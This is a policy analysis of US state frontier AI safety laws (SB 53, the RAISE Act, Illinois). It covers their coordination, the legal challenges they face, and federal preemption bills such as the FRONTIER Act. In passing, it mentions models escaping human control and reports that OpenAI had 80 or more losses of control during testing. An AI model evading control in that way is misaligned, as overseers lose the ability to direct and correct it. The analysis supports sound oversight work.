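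The count of 28 adopters slightly overstates the model's adoption. The NAIC warns on its map, *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026), that it hasn't determined whether each state's law contains all the model's elements. Michigan's legislators, for example, gave insurers ten business days instead of the model's 72 hours. Copied wording can also be unclear. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Bulletin 26-01* (2026) explains what "those terms" refers to in the state's new statute. The department chose a reading that matched how other states had implemented the model, partly to avoid conflicts between states.

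The passage concerned cases where Missouri is the insurer's home state. The model law differs most from the frontier AI laws in having a home state. An insurer reports a qualifying incident to its home regulator and sends its annual certificate only there. It generally has to notify another state directly only if the incident affects at least 250 of that state's residents and meets a further test of seriousness. The frontier AI laws have no home state, so each of the three offices gets its own report, however many local victims there are.

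New York has remained the most visible enforcer. Its first case, in July 2020, was against First American, a California-based title insurer, over a website flaw that had exposed customers' documents for years. The company settled for $1 million in November 2023, more than three years later. That amount is the maximum for a first violation of New York's frontier AI law. In November 2024 the department and the state's attorney general settled with the car insurers GEICO and Travelers for a combined $11.3 million. States that adopted the model seem to have announced far fewer cases, though commissioners can resolve many in private.

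The First American case also shows that a New York regulator will pursue a Californian company over a failure mainly on the company's own computers. The department could do this because First American had to follow the rule to keep its New York licence, but frontier developers hold no such licence.

### How much the frontier AI states share

Compared with insurance regulators, the three frontier AI states have a common text but little common machinery in their statutes.

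| | Insurance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the law | Model laws on most of the subjects that accreditation covers | Mostly California's wording in all three states |
| Examinations | The home state examines an insurer at least every five years | No routine examinations by officials; a private audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| Regular reports | The same financial statement goes to the home state, the other licensing states and the NAIC | Separate filings in each state |
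| Confidential material | Accredited states need the power to share it and must show they will | New York may share widely; California's and Illinois's clauses are narrower |
| Staff | Minimum qualifications, which outside reviewers check | No shared standard |
| Lead regulator | The home state | None |

The largest gap between insurance supervision and frontier AI supervision is the power to examine. Insurance examiners can inspect a company's books without suspecting a problem. Officials overseeing a frontier developer read what it sends them, and to get more they usually need an attorney general with a reason to investigate. The Illinois auditor will see more than the officials do, but works for a firm that the developer hires. Until some state gives its own staff access, shared supervision would mostly mean three offices discussing the same documents.

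The NAIC calculates financial ratios from every insurer's filing and flags unusual results for the insurer's home state, whose analysts might see nothing strange in a company they have followed for years. An office that compared all the large developers' risk summaries could similarly notice that one had stopped testing for something the others still test for, without needing to know which practice was correct.

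This would require the states to exchange confidential summaries. New York can already send its copies to other governments, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the office must restrict access to authorised staff. California would probably need new legislation, and its legislators would want to know whether a summary describing a model's weaknesses would be safe in Albany or Springfield. Accreditation offers a workable answer, because a state agrees to protect what it receives before others send it anything. The three states could write such conditions into an agreement without copying the rest of the NAIC's system, though none of their statutes sets up a body to do so.

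It is harder to say whether the states should also name a lead regulator. California is the obvious choice because most of the large developers have their headquarters there. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that California's early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risks for years. New York and Illinois could save effort by following those decisions, but other states relied on Tennessee in the same way. The NAIC defends reliance on the home state because it saves millions of dollars in duplicate examinations, but those savings come from a very large number of insurers. There are perhaps ten large frontier developers, so three states can each read every filing. Singer and colleagues also expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders,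 and a lead state could get in the way of that.

Peer review would also be less reliable with so few states. GAO thought that fifty commissioners were too close to judge one another, and with three states, two would judge the third knowing that they would be reviewed next. Developers would also have less reason to press states to get accredited. Insurers lobby for accreditation because it spares them repeated examinations, but it would save a frontier developer only a few short reports.

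Speed is a reason to prefer cooperation on supervisory practice to more shared statutes. The NAIC normally needs at least four years to add a new law to its accreditation standards, long enough for several generations of frontier AI models. It can change its standards for how insurance departments work without that wait. Bulletins are quicker still because commissioners can issue them without a legislature's approval, and 25 jurisdictions have adopted the NAIC's 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI.

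The California, New York and Illinois offices could start by adopting a common form for reporting critical safety incidents. Each state needs such a form, and a shared one would let the offices compare reports once the law allows them to exchange any. The NAIC's first big project, in the 1870s, was to get insurers in every state to fill in the same annual statement.

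## Whether the second law survives when the first one falls

A common reporting form is of little use to a state that has lost the law requiring the reports. But if California lost SB 53 in 2027, New York's law would still require the same developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Californians would also benefit, because the duty to publish a framework applies to the whole company. If Virginia repealed its privacy law, however, a Virginian couldn't use Oklahoma's to make a company delete her records, because that law protects only Oklahoma residents.

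If SB 53 fell, an engineer in San Francisco would lose the right to sue over retaliation, because New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Illinois doesn't require frameworks until 2028, so during 2027, the RAISE Act's first year, New York's attorney general would be the only official able to enforce a framework under a state frontier law.

### Five ways to lose a law

| How a state loses the law | Example | Does it disable a copy elsewhere? |
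|---|---|---|
| Repeal or weakening | Colorado's legislature repealed its AI Act in May 2026 | No |
| Delay | Colorado had earlier moved the Act's start from February to June 2026 | No |
| Refusal to enforce | Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off while a company sued | No |
| Injunction | A federal appeals court blocked a California law on climate risk reports in November 2025 | It depends on the judges' reasons |
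| Federal preemption | Congress bars states from regulating airline prices | Yes |

Repeal, delay and refusal to enforce affect one state's law at a time, while federal preemption would disable California's and New York's laws together. An injunction, a court order that stops a state from enforcing a law, can affect one law or both. If a judge blocked California's SB 53 over a mistake found only in its text, New York's law would be safe. A ruling that no state may make a company publish its views on risk would threaten every state law with that requirement.

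Refusing to enforce a law does less damage than repealing it, because the company still owes the duty and a later attorney general could sue over recent violations. But one official can block SB 53's penalties, since only the attorney general can sue for them.

What happens to one state's law can affect another's. Governor Hochul matched New York's text to California's, so if California weakened or repealed its law, that could give a New York governor a reason to ask for the same change.

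### The chance that at least one law stands

Let g be the probability that a common cause disables both laws over some period. Let h be the probability that each state loses its law for reasons of its own. A single law stands only if neither happens:

survival of one law = (1 − g)(1 − h)

When two states have the law, both would have to lose it separately. If those losses are independent, that has a probability of h × h, so:

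survival of at least one of two laws = (1 − g)(1 − h²)

If each law has an independent 0.2 chance of falling (h) and no common cause can bring down both, a single law survives with probability 0.80, and at least one of two survives with probability 0.96. If there is also a 0.3 chance (g) of a common cause that brings down both, those probabilities drop to 0.56 and 0.672.

| Illustrative case | g | h | One law stands | At least one of two stands | Gain |
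|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Common cause possible | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.672 | 0.112 |
| Common cause possible, both states committed | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.698 | 0.033 |
| Common cause possible, both states wavering | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.175 |

All these numbers are illustrative, because state AI laws are too new for anyone to estimate the real ones. The formula still shows that each additional copy helps less. With g at 0.3 and h at 0.2, a third law raises the chance that something survives from 0.672 to only 0.694, and no number of copies can raise it above 0.7.

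A second state's law is worth less as a fallback when the first state is firmly committed to its own. California seems to be, since its governor-elect has promised to strengthen SB 53. If so, the state is unlikely to repeal the law soon, and courts and the federal government are larger threats to it. By contrast, Colorado officials had doubts about their state's law.

### How Colorado lost its AI Act

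Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, concerned everyday decisions rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that built or used "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, report that Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had reservations about the act and warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" would make it hard to build a strong technology sector. Legislators could not agree on amendments, so they postponed the law.

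xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, but relied only on equal protection. It alleged that the Act forced companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Nobody opposed the department's request, and the court granted it the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

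Weiser soon joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, and on 27 April a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that companies would face no penalty for anything they did until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's planned motion to block the law. xAI agreed to file that motion, or an amended complaint, within 28 days of the state adopting new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026).

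The legislature then repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, a law on automated decision-making technology. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Weiser would hold a hearing on rules for the new law on 26 October, and that enforcement was still on hold and xAI's suit was continuing.

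Colorado's original Act never took effect, although no judge had ruled it unconstitutional. There was no close copy to fall back on, because Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025. A Virginia law would have helped Coloradans only if companies had applied its standard everywhere, since Colorado's Act protected the state's own residents.

New York also rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Laws seem most vulnerable before they take effect, when nobody has yet relied on them and industry still hopes to avoid the cost of complying. SB 53 is already in effect, but Illinois's framework and audit duties won't be for another year.

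### What the executive order can do

The Justice Department took an interest in Colorado after President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that criticised the Colorado Act by name and directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force, which began work in January 2026, cannot displace a state law by itself. The Commerce Department has to identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to grant an injunction. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for publishing a list of "onerous" state laws and had still not published one by late April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

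The order also threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list, and it asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could override California's and New York's transparency duties at once. But an agency can override state law only with powers that Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that Congress gave the commission power over AI models.

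The department's argument against Colorado would do little to weaken the frontier laws. SB 53 and its copies don't ask developers to change how their models treat different groups of people, so there is no obvious basis for an equal-protection claim against them. The administration has also stayed focused on Colorado. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws still named the Colorado Act, two months after its repeal.

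The department has since backed xAI against another state, Minnesota, which banned "nudify" tools that generate realistic nude images of real people. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the department had filed in support of xAI's challenge to the ban. A judge refused to block it on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* says this was mainly because xAI had waited about three months after Minnesota passed the law and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) later reported that xAI had blocked the ban, but says this happened before the ban took effect on 1 August, which doesn't fit the September ruling.

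The Minnesota judge's reasons would matter in a suit over frontier AI. A developer that has published a framework under SB 53 since January 2026 would struggle to explain why it suddenly needed emergency relief. It would struggle even more to show that New York's nearly identical duty caused irreparable harm, since it would be publishing the same document anyway.

No company is publicly known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and neither is the federal government. The largest developers had little reason to sue, because most already published frameworks and several had endorsed one of the laws. xAI is the most likely exception, and its lawsuit against another California law is the closest thing to a test of SB 53.

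### Whether a safety framework is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply different tests depending on what the state wants a company to say. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the rule is closely tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, which covers much commercial speech, requires only a substantial interest and a rule that reasonably fits it. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, and covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own products.

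California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first disclosures were due. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer*, the lenient test for compelled disclosures, to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. Without that test, many laws that make companies disclose facts about health, finance or the environment would become harder to defend.

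xAI also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. California denies that the company has identified any secret it would have to reveal, and Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty.

In March, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case went on. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

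xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The judges heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings until the appeals court rules.

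The judges could decide the appeal on grounds that barely affect the frontier laws, for example by agreeing with Bernal that xAI's evidence was too general. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could reach the disclosure duties in all three laws. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, written by advocates who filed a brief supporting California, calls xAI's argument a "roadmap" for challenging them.

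SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, and AB 2013 applies retroactively to models released since 2022. The comparison is closer for a free-speech challenge, because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts such as the size of a dataset, while an SB 53 framework contains a company's judgements about what is dangerous and how well its safeguards work.

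The Ninth Circuit has been wary of rules that make companies give opinions. In 2024 it ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content, and against a requirement that online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws* reports that the court's November 2025 injunction paused SB 261, which requires companies to describe their climate-related financial risks, but left in force SB 253, which requires figures on greenhouse gas emissions. At a later hearing, the judges asked about SB 261's extensive and potentially controversial disclosures. A framework on catastrophic risk looks more like SB 261 because it also involves describing risks.

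MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta calling AB 2013's training data summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between systems. This is California's main defence of the law, and it also fits the frontier laws less well, because few consumers would choose a chatbot based on its developer's plans for containing a model that escapes human control.

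The state could also argue that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than helping shoppers, and that SB 53 doesn't make anyone repeat an official message about risk, because each company writes its own framework. The frontier laws are better prepared for a lawsuit than Colorado's was. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), xAI complained that the Colorado Act lacked findings to show that the discrimination it banned existed. California's and New York's legislatures included findings in their laws, which would help show a judge why they acted.

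A loss might also be partial, because courts usually try to keep the valid parts of a statute. If judges struck down only the duty to publish, companies might still have to write frameworks, follow them and report incidents. But outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its promises unless it chose to publish its framework.

### Same words, different courts

A second law that duplicates the first is open to the same legal challenges. If xAI or another company found an argument that defeated California's framework duty, it could file almost the same brief against New York's and Illinois's, because all three require a company to publish the same kind of document.

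A Ninth Circuit ruling on SB 53 would not bind the courts that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws, because appeals from New York go to the Second Circuit and appeals from Illinois go to the Seventh. The Second Circuit has read *Zauderer* generously before. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, although the rule was not aimed at deceptive advertising. A law in Oregon or Washington would be a poorer fallback for SB 53 than New York's, because the Ninth Circuit covers those states too.

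In December 2024, three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California over its social media law, New York enacted a law modelled on California's. The ruling did not cancel New York's law, but the social media company X relied on that ruling when it sued New York in June 2025. A defeat for the first law can therefore leave the second in place but easier to challenge.

Suppose each appeals court has a 30 per cent chance of striking down the framework duty. If the judges in New York always followed those in California, the chance that both laws fell would be 30 per cent. If the two courts decided independently, it would be 9 per cent. If New York's judges followed a ruling against California's law 60 per cent of the time, it would be 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6). A copy of the law in another circuit can therefore add protection even if it has all the defects of the original.

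If appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take the case, and its ruling would then apply to both laws. That could take a year or two. In the meantime, New York's law would keep the framework duty in force for every developer it covers, including those based in California. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2025, federal injunctions normally block a law only for the parties that sued, so a victory for xAI might leave OpenAI and Google bound by SB 53.

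New York's law differs from California's in ways that change its legal risks somewhat, so it could survive a ruling against California's law that a verbatim copy would not. Its requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" compels more speech, which could make it harder to defend under the First Amendment, but its territorial limit could help it in a dormant Commerce Clause case.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

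The Supreme Court narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, its 2023 ruling on California's pork law. A state law can still fail the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, makes the most developed argument against state AI laws on these grounds. Six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep the *Pike* test. Four of them would have let the pork producers' lawsuit continue, citing extra costs of 9.2 per cent, or $290 million to $348 million. The others stressed that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate herd for the state, or stop selling there.

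A frontier developer can't always avoid a state's law by doing no business there. Perault and Ramaswamy object to laws that would cover a company in Washington state even if it never does business in the state that passed them. SB 53 and Illinois's Section 10 are both open to this objection. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that New York's law, despite its territorial limit, can also cover a developer whose model someone else deploys in the state. They cite a 2025 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled transactions in other states. The Eighth Circuit doesn't cover California, New York or Illinois, but its decision shows that challenges of this kind can still succeed after *Ross*.

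Perault and Ramaswamy's strongest complaint about the RAISE Act, made before Hochul's rewrite, was that it would burden start-ups. The final laws place most duties on large frontier developers. Even if a new state law cost those companies $20 million a year in total, that would be less than 7 per cent of the lower pork estimate.

### Whether more laws make the burden easier to prove

Some opponents of state regulation argue that each extra law makes all of them more vulnerable, because a challenger can point to the combined cost. If they are right, New York's law raises the risk to SB 53 instead of insuring against its loss. xAI complained in its Colorado suit that rules applied "in a patchwork across the country" can hamper innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026). The argument has some support in *Healy v. Beer Institute*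 (1989), where the Supreme Court said that judges should consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. The Court read that decision narrowly in *Ross*, but a challenger could still raise the point under *Pike*.

The combined cost matters most when state rules conflict. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver crossing both states would have had to change them. The three frontier laws don't conflict in this way, because a developer can comply with all of them at once.

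Copying the first law creates a different problem under *Pike*, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits to the state's own people. Lawyers defending a near copy would want to argue that it adds almost no burden because companies already comply with SB 53. A challenger could answer that it therefore gives New Yorkers almost no benefit either. New York could point to the reports its officials will receive and to its attorney general's power to sue when California's does not. Those benefits may be modest, but the law would fail only if the burden clearly exceeded them.

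So far, opponents have relied on the patchwork argument less in court than in politics. The executive order directs the task force to use the Commerce Clause, yet Cooper and colleagues found no mention of interstate effects in the Justice Department's complaint against Colorado. xAI did raise the Commerce Clause against Colorado, but the state replaced its law before a judge ruled on the claim. In politics, the argument has been persuasive even without many laws. Polis and Weiser worried about a patchwork when no other state had a close copy of Colorado's law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bill that would bar states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, making every copy unenforceable at once.

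The legal argument against the state laws could become stronger if the states stopped copying one another. California may set its own standards for testing models in 2027. If Illinois then required a different test of the same model, and a developer could not satisfy both with one set of safeguards, a judge would have a much better reason to compare the two laws to the conflicting truck mudguard rules in Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines.

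## How state copies affect what Congress does

Congress can override state AI laws without persuading a judge that they conflict. It has considered doing so several times since 2025, and the form of override it finally chooses could determine how much protection New York's and Illinois's laws add.

People who follow the federal bills disagree about how further state laws will affect that choice. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three frontier laws, told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". If he is right, each new state law raises the standard that a federal bill has to meet, and should also give more members of Congress a home-state law to defend. The opposite prediction is that when several states pass the same light requirements, Congress will enact them nationally and forbid anything stricter. CSIS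 found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law, and suggested that these state efforts could provide a blueprint for a federal framework that preempts the states.

Both predictions could come true, because they concern different kinds of second law. Wisor was talking about Illinois, whose legislature had just added an audit requirement. A verbatim copy doesn't raise the standard, so it can help in Washington only by giving that standard more defenders. It also makes the light requirements look more like a consensus.

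### From the moratorium to the SAFE AI Act

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported the vote in the same week that Senator Scott Wiener announced he was turning SB 53 into a transparency bill. No state had a frontier AI law at the time, so no such law can have influenced the vote. Senators were defending other state laws, such as deepfake and children's safety laws.

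House Republican leaders considered trying again that November to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, by adding it to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Opponents in Congress wrote to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without a moratorium, and President Trump issued his executive order instead.

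In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override "undue burdens" from the states. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states could keep general laws that protect children and consumers but should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Lawmakers in states with leading AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

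Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have required large developers, in exchange, to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

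Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt others, such as California's training-data law, AB 2013. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself makes no such distinction. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor in state law into a federal ceiling.

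Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day. The bill would still override state rules on catastrophic risk, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it would not affect state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing.

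In September Reuters reported on a separate Senate bill, whose terms Stan (2026) summarises in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had published no text.

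In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That draft, too, would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The direction changed on November 19, when Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, welcomed that it would let Utah set its own safeguards. Trahan's revisions to her own bill would also keep stronger state rules.

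| Date | Federal proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Frontier laws enacted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed | Ceiling with no federal duties | None |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ceiling on rules for AI development | California, New York |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year ceiling, with federal duties | California, New York |
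| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Ceiling on three subjects, with federal duties | All three |
| September 2026 | Senate draft, unpublished | Overrides state laws; scope unknown | All three |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | Floor | All three |

### What a ceiling or a floor leaves of each law

A federal ceiling prevents states from enforcing their own laws, whether they are verbatim copies or stricter. Under a federal floor, states can still enforce requirements that go beyond the federal standard, but a law that only matches the standard adds little.

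| Federal design | Verbatim copy of SB 53 | New York's law | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal duties | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Ceiling with federal duties | Unenforceable, though the attorney general may enforce the federal law | Loses the framework duty and the 72-hour deadline | Loses the framework duty and the state audit |
| Floor at SB 53's level | Adds at most another enforcer and a separate filing | Keeps the 72-hour deadline, the demand for detail and the power to write rules | Keeps the annual audit |
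| Floor that includes audits and fast reporting | Adds at most another enforcer | Keeps a few terms, such as the power to write rules | Adds little unless legislators strengthen it |

If Congress ever passes the SAFE AI Act as outlined, the last row is the most likely result. Maloy describes the bill as bringing in outside reviewers to check companies' work, so it would cover at least part of what Illinois added. The New York and Illinois laws would then add less, which is a good outcome for people in both states. Both states could also write stricter laws.

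A federal floor could even take away the one thing a verbatim copy usually adds, a second enforcer. If the federal law lets every state attorney general enforce it, New York's can sue whether or not New York has its own law. Both Obernolte-Trahan bills would allow this. Trahan's office wrote in June that it wanted several enforcers so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", which is also the argument for a second state law.

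### What the FRONTIER Act would remove and replace

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but Section 9 has no end date.

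The meaning of "new" in the bill is unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says the bill would take precedence over new state laws. If "new" refers to when a law was passed, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing laws, and a copy that Michigan passed in 2027 would be void. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" those three existing laws, so the sponsors seem to have meant obligations that the federal law doesn't contain. A state could then argue that a law repeating the federal duties word for word imposes nothing new. If that argument succeeded, the redundant law would survive, while stricter laws would lose the terms that made them useful. A judge would probably give the sponsors' summary some weight, but it isn't part of the bill.

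The list of three areas also omits retaliation against employees, so a San Francisco engineer would probably keep the right to sue over it under SB 53. That right would matter because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. New York's ownership statement, a form listing a company's shareholders, is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so the state might keep it while losing its framework duty.

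The same distinction would apply to California's proposals of 18 November. The bill would clearly block a state requirement for independent testing of models. But California could argue that it remains free to adopt an emergency power to shut down a model and a cap on recursive self-improvement, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The June draft would have blocked far more, because it covered anything that specifically regulated a model's development.

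In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would give people in every state several protections that the three state laws lack. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model weights and loss of control, and the sponsors' summary includes no requirement that anyone be hurt. OpenAI might have had to report many of its 80 or more losses of control during testing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

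Penalties would rise as well. The maximum would be $1 million per violation, the same as SB 53's, but each day would count as a separate violation, while SB 53 leaves courts to decide how to count violations. A developer that ignored its framework for 180 days could owe up to $180 million.

The federal bill would cover some developers that state laws do not, and release others that they do. It defines a large developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have to publish a framework for the first time. A company with $600 million in revenue and $400 million in spending would no longer have to, because the state laws that now bind it would be unenforceable. If the bill set a floor and left state laws in force, both companies would have to publish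 one.

A state attorney general who opted in could sue for the federal penalties and a court order, even in a state with no frontier law. But the state would have to notify the US attorney general, who could join the case. The bill's section on independent verification also bars a state from suing over violations that the US attorney general is already pursuing, and pauses a state suit if a federal one follows. If the federal government sued and then settled for a small penalty, the states might get nothing more. State suits under a state law that Congress had left in place would not be limited in this way.

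Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that a trade of this kind could be worth making. Bullock, who studies AI risks at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complicated audit scheme for companies based elsewhere. Illinois also has no rules to stop auditors from competing to be lenient. Federal officials could license auditors, revoke the licences of lenient ones and set minimum standards for frameworks. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

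Bullock still opposed the June draft. Bullock thought its wording was so broad that courts would have applied it to laws in Texas and Colorado that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock's larger objection was that the draft would block laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more dangerous and stricter rules become easier to pass. FRONTIER addresses much of the first objection, but as introduced it strengthens the second by dropping the three-year limit.

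### When a state accepts compliance with a federal rule

The three state laws provide for a federal rule that leaves them in force. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will comply through the designated federal rule meets California's reporting duty by following that rule. Breaking the federal rule also violates California's law, so the state's attorney general can sue even when federal officials do nothing.

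This arrangement removes duplicate paperwork but keeps the second enforcer. New York would still get a copy of each report, so its officials wouldn't depend on Washington to learn what happened. If a federal rule gave developers 15 days to report an incident, California could probably accept it, but New York would struggle to call it equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline.

Illinois's broader clause works only if the federal standard includes equivalent audits. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's duties as a floor, large developers would have to undergo an annual federal compliance audit. Illinois could accept that audit, and each developer would pay for only one. If Congress instead set the floor at SB 53's level, there would be no federal audit for Illinois to accept, and the state's own audit duty would still apply in full.

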